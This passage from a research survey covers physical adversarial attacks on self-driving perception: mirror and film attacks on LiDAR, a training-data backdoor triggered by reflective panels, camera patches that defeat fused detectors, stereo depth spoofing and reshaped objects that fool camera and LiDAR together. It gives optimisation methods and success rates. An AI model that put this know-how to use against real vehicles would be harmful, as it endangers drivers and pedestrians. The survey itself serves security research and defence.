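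In simulation, Shadow Hack succeeded every time at distances between 11 and 21 metres, against several LiDAR-only detectors. The researchers then used a real mirror sheet, which removed nearly all the points at distances of 1 to 14 metres. PointPillars, a detector that Apollo uses, detected a false car in up to 100% of trials at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres. A second detector, SECOND-IoU, did so in 98% of trials at 10 metres. Shadow Hack does not hide real cars. Its main danger is a sudden emergency stop with other traffic close behind, because a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 10 metres in about 0.7 seconds.

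Kobayashi and colleagues limit these claims to detectors trained on KITTI. If another dataset's annotators skip cars that have almost no LiDAR points, a detector trained on it is less likely to learn to associate an empty patch with a car. A detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data might also reject the false detection, because the mirror sheet appears on camera as a flat, shiny shape that looks nothing like a car. The experiments used LiDAR-only detectors, so they did not test this.

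The same researchers propose a defence called BBValidator, which stopped every Shadow Hack attack in their tests while keeping detection accuracy high. False cars of this kind have an obvious weakness, because they return almost no points at 10 metres, where a real car normally returns hundreds. However, rejecting every nearly empty box would also discard some real cars that are mostly hidden behind other vehicles.

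Checking for empty boxes would not catch the phantoms in *Seeing is Deceiving*, because they consist of real echoes redirected by a mirror. The same research group later tested mirrors on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. This work is summarised in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle-security symposium. Mirrors of only 0.18 square metres could produce a phantom that the software classified as a vehicle with a score of 74%. The error carried through to the car's planning and control software, where it caused emergency braking.

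### A reflective surface as a hidden trigger

Shadow Hack works by removing points. Chaturvedi and colleagues instead used a surface that returns strong echoes, and they attacked the detector during training. In their backdoor attack, MOBA, the attacker tampers with a small part of the training data. The trained detector then behaves normally until a small reflective panel on a car triggers the backdoor.

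The researchers added simulated panels to some of the cars in KITTI's point clouds and changed the labels on those cars. In one version of the attack, they made the car's labeled box much smaller. In another, they deleted the box so that the detector would learn to ignore the car. They then recorded about 500 matching camera images and point clouds of a real car carrying a real panel.

A good trigger has to return a strong echo from any direction. A glossy surface does so only when the laser hits it almost head-on, while a rough, matt surface scatters light widely, so some of it always comes back. Chaturvedi and colleagues scored materials at the common LiDAR wavelength of 905 nanometres using

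$$S = 0.2\,R_{\text{specular}} + 0.8\,R_{\text{diffuse}}$$

where $R_{\text{specular}}$ is mirror-like reflection and $R_{\text{diffuse}}$ is scattered reflection. Titanium dioxide, the pigment in ordinary white paint, scored highest.

The headline attack success rate of 93.50% is the average for three LiDAR-only detectors and one fused detector. For the version that shrinks boxes, the researchers define success as the proportion by which the box gets smaller, so 93.50% means that a car's box shrank to a small fraction of its size, not that the detectors missed 93.50% of cars. That would still be dangerous, because the planning software would leave far too little room around the car. The version that removes boxes made 95.33% of them disappear in a test on one of the LiDAR-only detectors.

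They also compared panels made from different materials, including paper versions that looked similar to the others.

| Surface of the panel | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide paint | 95.91% |
| Copper | 78.43% |
| Copper-coloured paper | 50.98% |
| Aluminium-coloured paper | 49.01% |
| White paper | 46.05% |
| Aluminium | 37.25% |

The paper panels looked much like the painted and metal ones but had quite a different effect, so a panel's appearance is a poor guide to what it does to a LiDAR detector. Real aluminium did worse than paper that imitated it, presumably because smooth metal reflects most of the laser light away from the sensor.

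Still, plain paper shrank the boxes by about half, a large effect that suggests reflectance is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, the researchers varied the intensity values they gave the simulated panels during training. The success rate was 95.91% with realistic values, 91.83% with random ones and 81.63% with no intensity information, so the network must also have been using something else. One likely candidate is the position of the points, because the panel covered part of a car window, where a LiDAR normally records very few points.

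The choice of material in MOBA clearly matters, but it probably works partly by ensuring that a dense cluster of points appears in an unusual place. Reflectance alone therefore probably doesn't explain how MOBA controls a detector. *Mirage*, the backdoor that moves points while leaving their intensities fixed, is consistent with this explanation.

A backdoor attack also can't show how a normally trained detector would react to the panel, because the tampered detectors had learned to respond to it. An ordinary detector might ignore the panel entirely, and the attack's success depends largely on the attacker's access to the training data.

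More surprisingly, the fused detector, MVX-Net from 2019, also learned to shrink a car's box when the panel appeared in the point cloud, even though Chaturvedi and colleagues left all the camera images unaltered during training. The attack was slightly more effective on MVX-Net than on any of the LiDAR-only detectors. Clean images did not protect the system, at least when training had taught it to follow the LiDAR trigger. Because the attack came in through the LiDAR, the result gives little indication of what happens when a fused detector receives a false image and a correct point cloud.

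### One film that works on both kinds of sensor

*Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, by Calipari, Kühr and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, won a best paper award at VehicleSec in August 2026. The researchers covered sensors with direction turning film, which bends light by a fixed angle. The detectors still found objects with nearly the same confidence but put them in the wrong place.

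With a LiDAR, the film bends each pulse on the way out, and the echo follows the same path back. The LiDAR therefore measures almost exactly the right distance but assigns it to the wrong direction. If the film turns the view sideways by an angle $\varphi$, an object straight ahead at distance $d$ appears to move sideways by

$$\Delta y = d \sin\varphi$$

At 20 degrees, a pedestrian 25 metres ahead appears 8.6 metres to one side, more than two lanes away. The film also shifts camera images, moving the pedestrian 364 pixels from the centre of the image when the focal length is 1,000 pixels.

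Calipari and colleagues tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a self-driving research vehicle. A shift of 20 degrees badly affected camera-based lane detection and LiDAR odometry, which estimates the car's own movement by comparing successive point clouds. The researchers conclude that these errors could send a car into the oncoming lane. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026), an article in the German trade press, says that an inconspicuous film on the sensors can cause serious accidents. The worry is reasonable, but a commercial car may also check its position against a map, its wheel sensors and radar, which might reveal the error in time.

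Of these attacks, the film comes closest to a single covering for both sensors, because the same type of material works on a LiDAR and a camera. Most cars would need at least two pieces, since the camera and the LiDAR usually sit behind separate windows. The abstract describes the effects on LiDAR odometry and camera lane detection separately and mentions no trial with both sensors covered at once.

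If the film covers only the LiDAR, the camera still places the pedestrian straight ahead. The two sensors' readings then differ by the same angle for every object, which should be easy to detect. If matching films cover both sensors, their readings agree but are wrong, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

The films would have to match fairly well for this to work. If they refract light, as a prism does, they will bend visible light slightly more than near-infrared. For common clear plastics, the difference should be about a degree or less on a 20-degree shift, which is less than half a metre at 25 metres. That might be small enough for software to handle as imperfect calibration, though nobody seems to have tested this.

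### Why colour stays with the camera and bent light does not

The film works on both sensors because both depend on the assumption that light reaches them in a straight line. It doesn't exploit anything a neural network has learned, and its makers didn't design it against a detector. It is therefore strong evidence that cameras and LiDAR share a physical weakness, but not evidence that adversarial patterns transfer between them.

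The Translucent Patch relies on colours and positions that the researchers tuned against a camera detector, and a LiDAR does not record visible colour. In MOBA's tests with paper panels, surfaces that looked alike had different effects on detectors that use LiDAR. Li, Du and colleagues' camera-guided edits to a simulated pedestrian barely affected a fused detector. Together, these findings make it unlikely that a printed pattern would disrupt a LiDAR-only detector through its colours alone.

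A coloured pattern could still affect the output of a fused detector that gives the image too much weight. In MOBA, a fused detector responded to a trigger in one sensor's data even though the other sensor's data was clean, but only after the researchers had tampered with the detector's training.

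## Can a changed camera image overrule correct LiDAR data?

A changed camera image can overrule correct LiDAR data in most of the fused detectors that researchers have attacked this way. Even when the LiDAR records a pedestrian correctly and the point cloud reaches the software intact, a false image can make the detector miss the person, because its output also depends on the image. The attacker does not have to tamper with the detector's training, which Chaturvedi and colleagues did in MOBA. The damage varies widely between detectors, depending on where the software merges the two sensors' data and on the kind of network that processes the image.

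### A score with two sources of evidence

A detector's last step usually adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In a much simplified fused detector, the score for one pedestrian might be

$$s = \sigma(e_L + e_C + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $e_L$ is the evidence from the LiDAR, $e_C$ is the evidence from the camera and $b$ is a fixed bias that keeps the score low when there is little evidence of either kind.

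Suppose the LiDAR evidence is +1.2, the camera evidence is +0.8 and the bias is −1.0. The sum is 1.0 and the score is 0.73, above a threshold of 0.5. An attacker alters the image until the camera evidence falls to −1.9. The sum becomes −1.7 and the score drops to 0.15, so the software discards the detection even though the LiDAR evidence is still +1.2.

If the camera had stopped working, its term would be 0, the score would be 0.55, and the car would still report the pedestrian. A false image can therefore do more harm than no image, and a detector that works when the camera fails in testing may still fail under attack. If the LiDAR evidence were stronger, at +3.5 instead of +1.2, the score under the same attack would be 0.65 and the car would still report the pedestrian.

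Cheng and colleagues make the argument more generally in *Fusion Is Not Enough*. Their simplified network joins two image features to three LiDAR features and multiplies them by a matrix of weights $w$ to produce three merged features. If an attack changes the first image feature by $\Delta_1$, each merged feature $c_i$ becomes

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\,\Delta_1$$

The error reaches every merged feature that gives the altered image feature any weight, and a larger weight causes more damage. Real detectors stack many of these merging layers with nonlinear steps between them, so after a few layers there is no separate camera term that later software could inspect or subtract.

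### How the error travels through each kind of fusion

In data-level fusion, a changed image puts wrong labels on correct LiDAR points. In the method of Vora and colleagues, a point on a pedestrian might have a score of 0.90 for pedestrian and 0.05 for background. An attack on the image network could change those scores to 0.04 and 0.93. The point's coordinates and intensity stay the same, but the detector may still miss the pedestrian, because it learned in training that a few points labelled as background are usually a post or a bush. The later PointAugmenting design attaches learned image features to each point instead of class scores, and a changed image can corrupt those features in the same way. Frustum designs fail more abruptly, because if the image network misses the pedestrian, the detector never searches the pedestrian's points.

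With feature-level fusion, the changed image alters the camera features in the shared map. The camera network also estimates how far away each image feature is, so an attack can put misleading features in the pedestrian's cell of the map or move the correct ones to another cell. Later layers combine the camera and LiDAR features, and the LiDAR features in that cell may no longer be enough to detect the pedestrian.

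Detectors that use object queries differ in where those queries come from. TransFusion and DeepInteraction start from LiDAR features, although they use merged features to choose among them. The two detectors called BEVFusion, developed separately at MIT and Peking University, start from the merged map. Cheng and colleagues found that an attack can work even when a detector starts from LiDAR features, because its later layers still use the image.

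A correct LiDAR detection is most likely to survive in decision-level fusion, provided the car accepts detections made by only one of the two detectors. A network that rescores boxes by how well the detectors agree may lower the score of a LiDAR box that has no matching camera box, but it can't move the box.

Even a system that accepts a detection from either sensor protects only the objects that its LiDAR detector can find without the camera. The distant pedestrian described earlier scored 0.4 from LiDAR alone, below the threshold, so the LiDAR detector would not report the pedestrian. Decision-level fusion loses some accuracy on such objects in normal driving, but it keeps one sensor's errors from affecting the other's detections.

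Cheng and colleagues did not attack decision-level fusion. They expect the result of such an attack to depend on how much weight the software gives each sensor, and they suggest that LiDAR attacks on Baidu's Apollo succeeded because Apollo gave more weight to LiDAR. By the same reasoning, a camera attack on Apollo should have less effect. Apollo and Autoware.AI, the main publicly available driving systems, both used decision-level fusion in 2023, so the experiments below do not apply directly to either.

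### A map of where the image is vulnerable

Earlier attacks on fused detectors, including those of Cao and colleagues and of Tu and colleagues (2021), used specially shaped objects to alter both the LiDAR data and the image. Cheng and colleagues tested whether a printed patch could fool these detectors through the camera alone. They first had to find where in the image the patch needed to be, which differed between detectors.

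To find out, they let an optimiser alter the whole image but charged it for every area it altered. If $x$ is the image, $p$ is the perturbation and $M$ is a mask with values between 0 (leave alone) and 1 (replace completely), the altered image is

$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + p \odot M$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The optimiser adjusts $p$ and $M$ together to minimise $L_{adv} + \lambda L_{mask}$. The first term is the mean square of the detector's object scores, so lowering it hides objects. The second is the mean square of the mask values, which makes altering the image expensive. The mask ends up bright only where a change lowers the scores enough to pay for itself. Throughout this process, the detector receives the original, correct LiDAR data.

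Ordinary heat maps of a network's attention show what a detector uses to recognise an object, which is mostly the object. They would not have been enough to answer the question, because they would not reveal that changing an empty stretch of road could make the detector miss a pedestrian standing nearby.

The maps showed two types of detector. Those the researchers called "object-sensitive" had maps that were bright only in the areas covered by vehicles and pedestrians, while "globally sensitive" detectors had maps that were bright almost everywhere, including the road. The researchers defined a detector as object-sensitive if its map was, on average, more than three times as bright on objects as on the background.

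### Six fused detectors under attack

Cheng and colleagues tested six fused detectors from around 2022 on nuScenes data, along with BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, for comparison. PointAugmenting uses data-level fusion, and the other five fused detectors use feature-level fusion. The attacks were white-box, and the researchers added the patches to the images digitally, with the perspective they would have in the scene.

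One attack used a patch on the road to hide nearby objects, and the other used a patch on a vehicle to hide only that vehicle. In the table, the mAP columns cover all objects in the road-patch scene, and the score columns are averages for the patched vehicle.

| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
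| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch severely degraded the performance of the two globally sensitive detectors but barely affected the other four fused detectors. Pedestrian detection suffered particularly badly. Its average precision fell from 0.990 to 0.242 in BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.989 to 0.337 in BEVFusion-MIT, even though no pedestrian carried a patch and the LiDAR data was correct for all of them.

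Patches on the vehicle worked against every detector. The average score across the six fused detectors fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the researchers' threshold of 0.3, while the mAP for other objects hardly changed. A detector's resistance to the road patch did not predict its resistance to the vehicle patch. TransFusion was unaffected by the road patch but had the largest drop when the patch was on the vehicle, while BEVFusion-MIT had the smallest.

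These results cast doubt on the idea that strong LiDAR evidence will outweigh a false image. The target vehicle was driving close in front of the car, where a LiDAR collects the most points, and the patch covered only about a ninth of the target's rear. The correct LiDAR data helped, but far less than a second sensor should. BEVFormer, which had no LiDAR data, lost 90% of its score for the vehicle, while the fused detectors lost an average of 79%.

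The tests cover a broad set of detectors but very few scenes. All the road-patch results come from a single nuScenes scene, with the car waiting at a traffic light. The researchers used the first 245 frames to design the patch and the other 245 to test it. Other road users moved between the two halves, but the junction and camera position stayed the same. The vehicle-patch results also come from one scene and one vehicle. The drop from 0.824 to 0.353 is good evidence that a camera attack can severely degrade this detector's performance, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen across a city.

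The road patch also worked only at short range. In another test on BEVFusion-PKU, a patch 9 metres away lowered mAP by 59%, one at 9.5 metres lowered it by 9%, and one at 10 metres had almost no effect. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a distant patch covers fewer pixels. Such an attack would mainly threaten people near a stopped or slow-moving car, such as pedestrians crossing in front of it as it prepares to move off.

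### What the camera adds and what it can take away

Cheng and colleagues describe the camera as the less important sensor in these detectors, and the accuracy figures they list support this. The figures are the mAP scores that each detector's developers reported on nuScenes after training it with different sensors.

| Detector | Camera only | LiDAR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 |
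| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 |
| TransFusion | not reported | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| DeepInteraction | not reported | 0.692 | 0.699 |

Altered camera images can make a fused detector perform worse than a LiDAR-only one. Adding cameras to BEVFusion-PKU raised its mAP by only 0.030, but the road patch lowered it by 0.471 in its test scene. The detector was trained on pairs of images and point clouds that agreed, and nothing in that training requires it to fall back on LiDAR when they don't.

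Testing only with random noise can also mislead engineers into thinking that the camera hardly matters. The researchers found that replacing randomly chosen pixels with random values reduced the fused detectors' accuracy much less than moving randomly chosen LiDAR points did. Random pixel errors partly cancel because some raise the score and others lower it, but an attacker chooses errors that all lower it.

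### Why the road matters to some detectors

The difference between the two sensitivity types seems to come from the network that processes the image. The two BEVFusion detectors use Swin Transformer, whose attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and the camera-only BEVFormer use ResNet, which builds its features from small windows, usually three pixels by three. A pattern on the road can therefore affect the features computed for a pedestrian several metres away more easily in Swin than in ResNet.

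Fusion itself could be another explanation, because both BEVFusion detectors also start their queries from the merged map. Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet in place of Swin and kept the rest of the design. The bright areas of its sensitivity map then shrank towards the objects, which suggests that the image network is the cause. However, they report only the new map for the retrained detector, not a result for the road patch.

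They recommend ResNet as the safer choice. ResNet would probably make patches on the road less effective, but the detectors that used it were just as vulnerable to patches on the vehicle.

### New photographs with old LiDAR data

Cheng and colleagues also tested a printed patch. They took 30 frames from nuScenes in which three pedestrians were crossing in front of the car, then photographed three volunteers standing in matching positions at another junction, with and without the patch on the ground. They replaced the front camera images in the dataset with these photographs, kept the original LiDAR data and ran BEVFusion-PKU on the combined data.

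The volunteers' average score was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it. The pedestrians they replaced had scored 0.673, so the substitution did not noticeably lower the score. All three volunteers' scores fell by about two-thirds, and the lowest was 0.194.

No LiDAR scanned the patch or the volunteers, so the test can't show what happens when a car with both sensors drives up to a patch, and calling it a physical attack on a fused system would overstate it. The test does suit the narrower question of whether an error can propagate, because it paired an altered image with an unaltered point cloud. It omits any effect of the printed sheet on the LiDAR, but the sheet would only slightly change the intensity of a few points on the road, and there is no reason to expect those changes to restore the detection.

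A simulation filled part of this gap by having a simulated car record images and point clouds of the same scene. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.457 to 0.184, even though the researchers had designed the patch using different pedestrians. The drop ranged from 53% to 66% across four simulated times of day, so the attack still worked when the light changed.

### How much protection the other sensor gives

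Correct LiDAR data was more useful in a later experiment. In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked several detectors using data from a driving simulator. They put a patch on each vehicle to fool the camera and, in some runs, a specially shaped object on top to fool the LiDAR.

The patches lowered mAP to 0.00 for both cars and pedestrians on BEVDet4D, a camera-only detector that uses a sequence of images. A camera attack on DAL, which fuses camera and LiDAR data, left mAP at 0.20 for cars and 0.13 for pedestrians. Attacking DAL's LiDAR data as well lowered both figures to 0.00. The researchers conclude that an attacker has to corrupt every input to succeed completely, because a detector can still use any input left intact.

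The paper gives no score for DAL without an attack, so the effect of the camera attack alone is hard to judge. Camera-only detectors scored 0.22 and 0.24 for cars on the simulated data without an attack. If DAL normally scored 0.25, the camera attack did little, but if it normally scored 0.60, the attack removed two-thirds of its accuracy. The comparison between the two kinds of attack is still sound, and attacking one sensor was clearly weaker than attacking both.

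This is consistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who also never reduced a fused detector's mAP to zero. They measured how far one vehicle's score fell, while Yang and colleagues measured accuracy over all the vehicles or pedestrians in the simulation. A detector can miss one critical car and still have a fairly high mAP. When a pedestrian is directly in front of the car, the detector's score for that pedestrian is more relevant than its mAP.

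A comparison with radar helps explain why some fused detectors are affected more than others. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar systems: two object detectors and three depth estimators. They blurred or distorted the front camera's images and left the radar data correct. They did not design these black-box attacks against any particular network, so the attacks were much cruder than an optimised patch.

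Crude attacks were enough to lower detection accuracy. The heaviest Gaussian blur cut mAP by about a quarter in two detectors, from 0.363 to 0.272 in RADIANT and from 0.473 to 0.353 in CRN. Most other kinds of blur lowered the scores to nearly the same values, and making them stronger had no further effect. This is probably because the researchers blurred only one of the six cameras on nuScenes cars, so the loss for objects directly ahead may have been much greater than a quarter. The depth estimators did worse, and the average error of one rose about fivefold.

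Attacks on the radar data did far less damage than attacks on the camera images. In a separate run, CRN's mAP fell only from 0.575 to 0.559 after the researchers removed 70% of the radar points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the detectors use each sensor. The detectors commonly use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal and give little weight to points with low confidence. This filters out most false radar data before it can do harm, but camera data goes through no such filter.

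LiDAR produces much denser data than radar, so a detector that uses LiDAR needs the camera less. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that random damage to images had little effect and only optimised patches had a severe one. But relying on LiDAR makes a detector vulnerable to changes in the LiDAR data. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) made a car undetectable to a fused detector by adding a few points above it in the point cloud, without changing the image.

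### Three-dimensional points computed from images

In the attacks described so far, the false image conflicts with correct LiDAR points. Some systems also use images to make additional 3D points, so a camera attack can alter the 3D geometry too. Researchers call a point cloud computed entirely from images "pseudo-LiDAR". The software estimates a distance for each pixel, then places a point at that distance along the pixel's line of sight. The result has the same format as a real point cloud, so a detector designed for LiDAR can process it.

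If an attack makes the software overestimate the distance to a pedestrian, the pedestrian's whole cluster of points moves farther from the car. A LiDAR-style detector then reports the pedestrian in the wrong place, or misses the person because the cluster is too large for its distance. Because no laser measured any of those points, this is an ordinary camera attack, though it could easily be mistaken for one that transfers from camera to LiDAR.

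Some data-level designs fill the gaps between laser beams by adding computed points, called virtual points, to the real point cloud. Cheng and colleagues consider these points the weakest part of such designs, though they base this on other studies and did not test it. They might be right, because virtual points could greatly outnumber real ones. In the earlier example, an adult 25 metres away covers about 1,600 pixels but returns only about three rows of laser points, so turning even a tenth of those pixels into virtual points would be enough.

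The distance estimates can come from one camera or two, and printed patterns can mislead those from one camera. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (Zheng, 2024) reports distance errors of more than 10 metres in an experiment on model vehicles.

Two cameras side by side allow a geometric measurement, which sounds harder to fool. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, shrinks as the object gets farther away. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the separation between the cameras and $p$ is the disparity in pixels, the distance is

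$$d = \frac{fB}{p}$$

For a stereo pair of cameras half a metre apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 25 metres away has a disparity of 20 pixels. An error of one pixel can make the pedestrian appear 1.3 metres farther away. At 50 metres, the same error adds 5.6 metres. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, states that the precision of stereo depth generally gets worse with the square of the distance.

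The formula is reliable, but the software must first find the same spot in both images, and repeating patterns make that difficult. If the object is covered in stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, a stripe in the left image matches the neighbouring stripes in the right image almost as well as the correct one. Choosing a neighbour changes the disparity from 20 pixels to 12 or 28, which puts the object at 41.7 or 17.9 metres. The error is larger when the object appears too far away because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

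In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can control errors of this kind. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, which can influence the match the software chooses. Simple repeating patterns caused the errors without being optimised against a neural network. On the ZED2, a widely used commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

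The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. Such patterns affected two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks that estimate depth from stereo images. In a test with a real vehicle, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that regular patterns such as fences can cause similar errors without any attacker.

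An earlier study, *DepthVanish* (2025), found simple repetition less effective. Repeated textures that worked well in digital tests performed poorly as printed patches, and the researchers had to optimise both the texture and the gaps between repetitions to fool an Intel RealSense depth camera. The two studies used different patterns and had different aims, since a patch that makes depth estimates fail need not shift an object by a chosen distance. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also succeeded against a RealSense camera, so the earlier result is not a reason to dismiss simple patterns. It does suggest that the details of the pattern matter a great deal, and that most striped objects on the road will not produce errors of 20 metres.

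Stereo cameras can fail in a similar way to fused detectors, with one corrupted input spoiling the combined output. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that an adversarial pattern of scratches on one of a commercial stereo camera's two lens covers made the combined, or "fused", depth estimate wrong, even though the other view was clean. Stereo matching can't fall back on the clean view alone, because disparity requires two views. Depth estimates can also be wrong without an attacker. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that pictures and replayed videos could fool networks that estimate depth from a single image, while stereo matching failed on glass and mirrors.

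Adding a real LiDAR should limit errors like these, because its distance measurements don't depend on matching patterns. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) proposes using LiDAR as a reliable reference to correct stereo errors, but does not test the idea. Bhupathiraju and colleagues included SGM-DDC, a system that combines stereo matching with LiDAR measurements. However, the shifts of 20 and 12 metres come from the ZED2, which has no LiDAR, and the abstract of *Illusion of Depth* gives no separate figure for SGM-DDC.

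In the striped example, the LiDAR would still place three rows of points on the object at 25 metres, while the stereo software would place everything between those rows at 41.7 metres. A system that only averaged the two would report a distance that neither sensor had measured. A system that used the laser points to choose between the competing stripe matches could recover the correct distance for the whole object, because the correct match is among the candidates and one good laser point is enough to identify it.

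## Can one physical object fool both sensors?

One physical object can fool both sensors, at least in simulation and in a few physical tests. Cao and colleagues reshaped a traffic cone so that a camera detector and a separate LiDAR detector both missed it in all 100 simulated street scenes. Unlike the camera attacks described so far, a joint attack like this leaves no correct LiDAR detection to fall back on.

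Results vary much more for detectors that merge learned features. In one simulated comparison, the same attack method hid a traffic cone from one such detector in 73% of cases and from another in 3%.

### One mesh, two simulated sensors

The gradient method improves an object through hundreds or thousands of small changes, and it would be impractical to print a new object and drive past it after each one. Researchers therefore simulate what both sensors would record. They usually represent the object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. The positions of the triangles' corners, called vertices, determine the object's shape, and the colours on the triangles determine its texture.

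A simulated LiDAR fires beams at the same angles as a real one. If a beam leaves the LiDAR at point $o$ in direction $r$ and hits a triangle, the recorded point is

$$p = o + t\,r, \qquad t = \frac{n\cdot(a-o)}{n\cdot r}$$

where $a$ is one of the triangle's vertices, $n$ is the direction the triangle faces and $t$ is the distance along the beam. Moving a vertex changes $t$, so the point slides along its beam but never sideways. If a surface facing the LiDAR bulges by 2 centimetres, for example, its points come 2 centimetres closer. This restriction rules out the impossible point clouds of early digital attacks, which shifted points in any direction.

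A simulated camera draws the same mesh into the photograph at the matching position and size. Moving a vertex changes the object's outline and shading, while recolouring a triangle changes its pixels directly. The software also works out which parts of the scene the object would hide, then runs the detector on the altered image and point cloud.

Let $L$ measure how confidently the detector finds the target, $P$ be the altered point cloud and $I$ the altered image. The gradients for the vertices $v$ and the colours $c$ are

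$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial P}\frac{\partial P}{\partial v} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\frac{\partial I}{\partial v}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\frac{\partial I}{\partial c}$$

The gradient for shape adds up the effects on both sensors, so the attacker has to choose a shape that works on both. A dent that weakens LiDAR detection but makes the object clearer to the camera brings little net gain. These simulations don't model how paint reflects near-infrared light, so the gradient for colour has no LiDAR term and the attacker can choose colours purely for the camera.

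Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, used this method to design an object that hides the car carrying it on its roof. Apart from terms that keep the surface smooth and encourage false detections elsewhere, they minimised

$$L = -\sum_b \mathrm{IoU}(b,b^*)\,\log(1-s_b)$$

where $b$ runs over the candidate boxes that overlap the car, $b^*$ is the car's true box and $s_b$ is the candidate's score. A box with a score of 0.9 adds about 22 times as much to the total as an equally well-placed box with a score of 0.1, so lowering the most confident detections matters most. The researchers averaged this quantity over the vehicles in their training data, so that a single object would work on many cars in many scenes. Their simulation left out transparency, reflective materials and shadows.

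### Getting past the steps without gradients

Cao and colleagues changed only the object's shape, but calculating how to change it was harder because Apollo's LiDAR detectors use statistics for each map cell rather than raw points. A point is either inside a cell (1) or outside it (0). Moving a point slightly usually leaves that value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the surface.

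While designing the object, the researchers replaced this all-or-nothing test with partial membership. For cells with sides of length 1, a point's membership of a nearby cell is

$$m = (1-d_x)(1-d_y)(1-d_z)$$

where $d_x$, $d_y$ and $d_z$ are the distances between the point and the cell's centre along the three axes. Membership now changes smoothly as the point moves, but it is inaccurate. In the researchers' example, a point inside a cell has distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a membership of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, although the correct value is 1. An object tuned to such numbers might not fool the real detector. They therefore replaced each plain distance $u$ with a steep S-shaped curve,

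$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\big(\mu\,(u-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

When $\mu$ is large, $d$ is close to 0 inside the cell and close to 1 outside it. Membership in the example rises to 1.0, and the curve still has a usable slope near the cell's edge. Summing the memberships gives the number of points in a cell, and the other statistics are calculated from the same values.

Apollo and Autoware.AI also merge their detections with fixed rules, which have no useful gradient either. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by minimising the sum of the two detectors' confidence scores, because the rules have no detections to merge if both scores fall far enough.

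The gradient method hid a traffic cone in every scene. Random dents of a similar size hid it in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and error, hid it in 9% after trying twice as many designs as the gradient method.

### From simulated cones to printed ones

Cao and colleagues paired two LiDAR detectors from Apollo with two camera detectors, one from Apollo and one (YOLOv3) from Autoware.AI. They chose KITTI scenes in which the system always detected the ordinary version of each object. Both detectors in each pair missed the reshaped traffic cone and bench in every scene. Both missed a reshaped toy car large enough to seat a child in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the pairing.

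The changes were small, moving no vertex more than 2 centimetres along any axis on objects at least a metre tall. With a limit of half a centimetre, the cone still went undetected in 76% of scenes. The 105 people surveyed generally considered the reshaped cone as innocent as the original. However, the researchers knew the detectors' internals and optimised each shape for a particular scene, which makes an attack easier.

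Averaging the objective over many random shifts and rotations of the object raised the average success rate from about 80% to about 96% across distances of 5 to 35 metres.

Their physical test of both sensors was much smaller in scale than their LiDAR road test. They printed a cone about 15 centimetres tall, stood it on a miniature road, and recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR, then scaled up the point cloud. The system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both detectors missed the reshaped cone at 18. The attack evidently survived printing and real sensor noise. The scaled distance was only 3 to 3.5 metres, though, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would work when a car needs to detect the cone from 30 metres away.

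The researchers tested the attack in a driving simulator, where Apollo drove a car at 30 kilometres per hour on a single-lane road. The car crashed in all 100 runs with the reshaped cone and stopped in all 100 runs with the ordinary cone. Both detectors missed the reshaped cone in every frame.

For *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) later ran a full-size road test. They tried to hide a car from a test vehicle that carried a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, each with its own detector.

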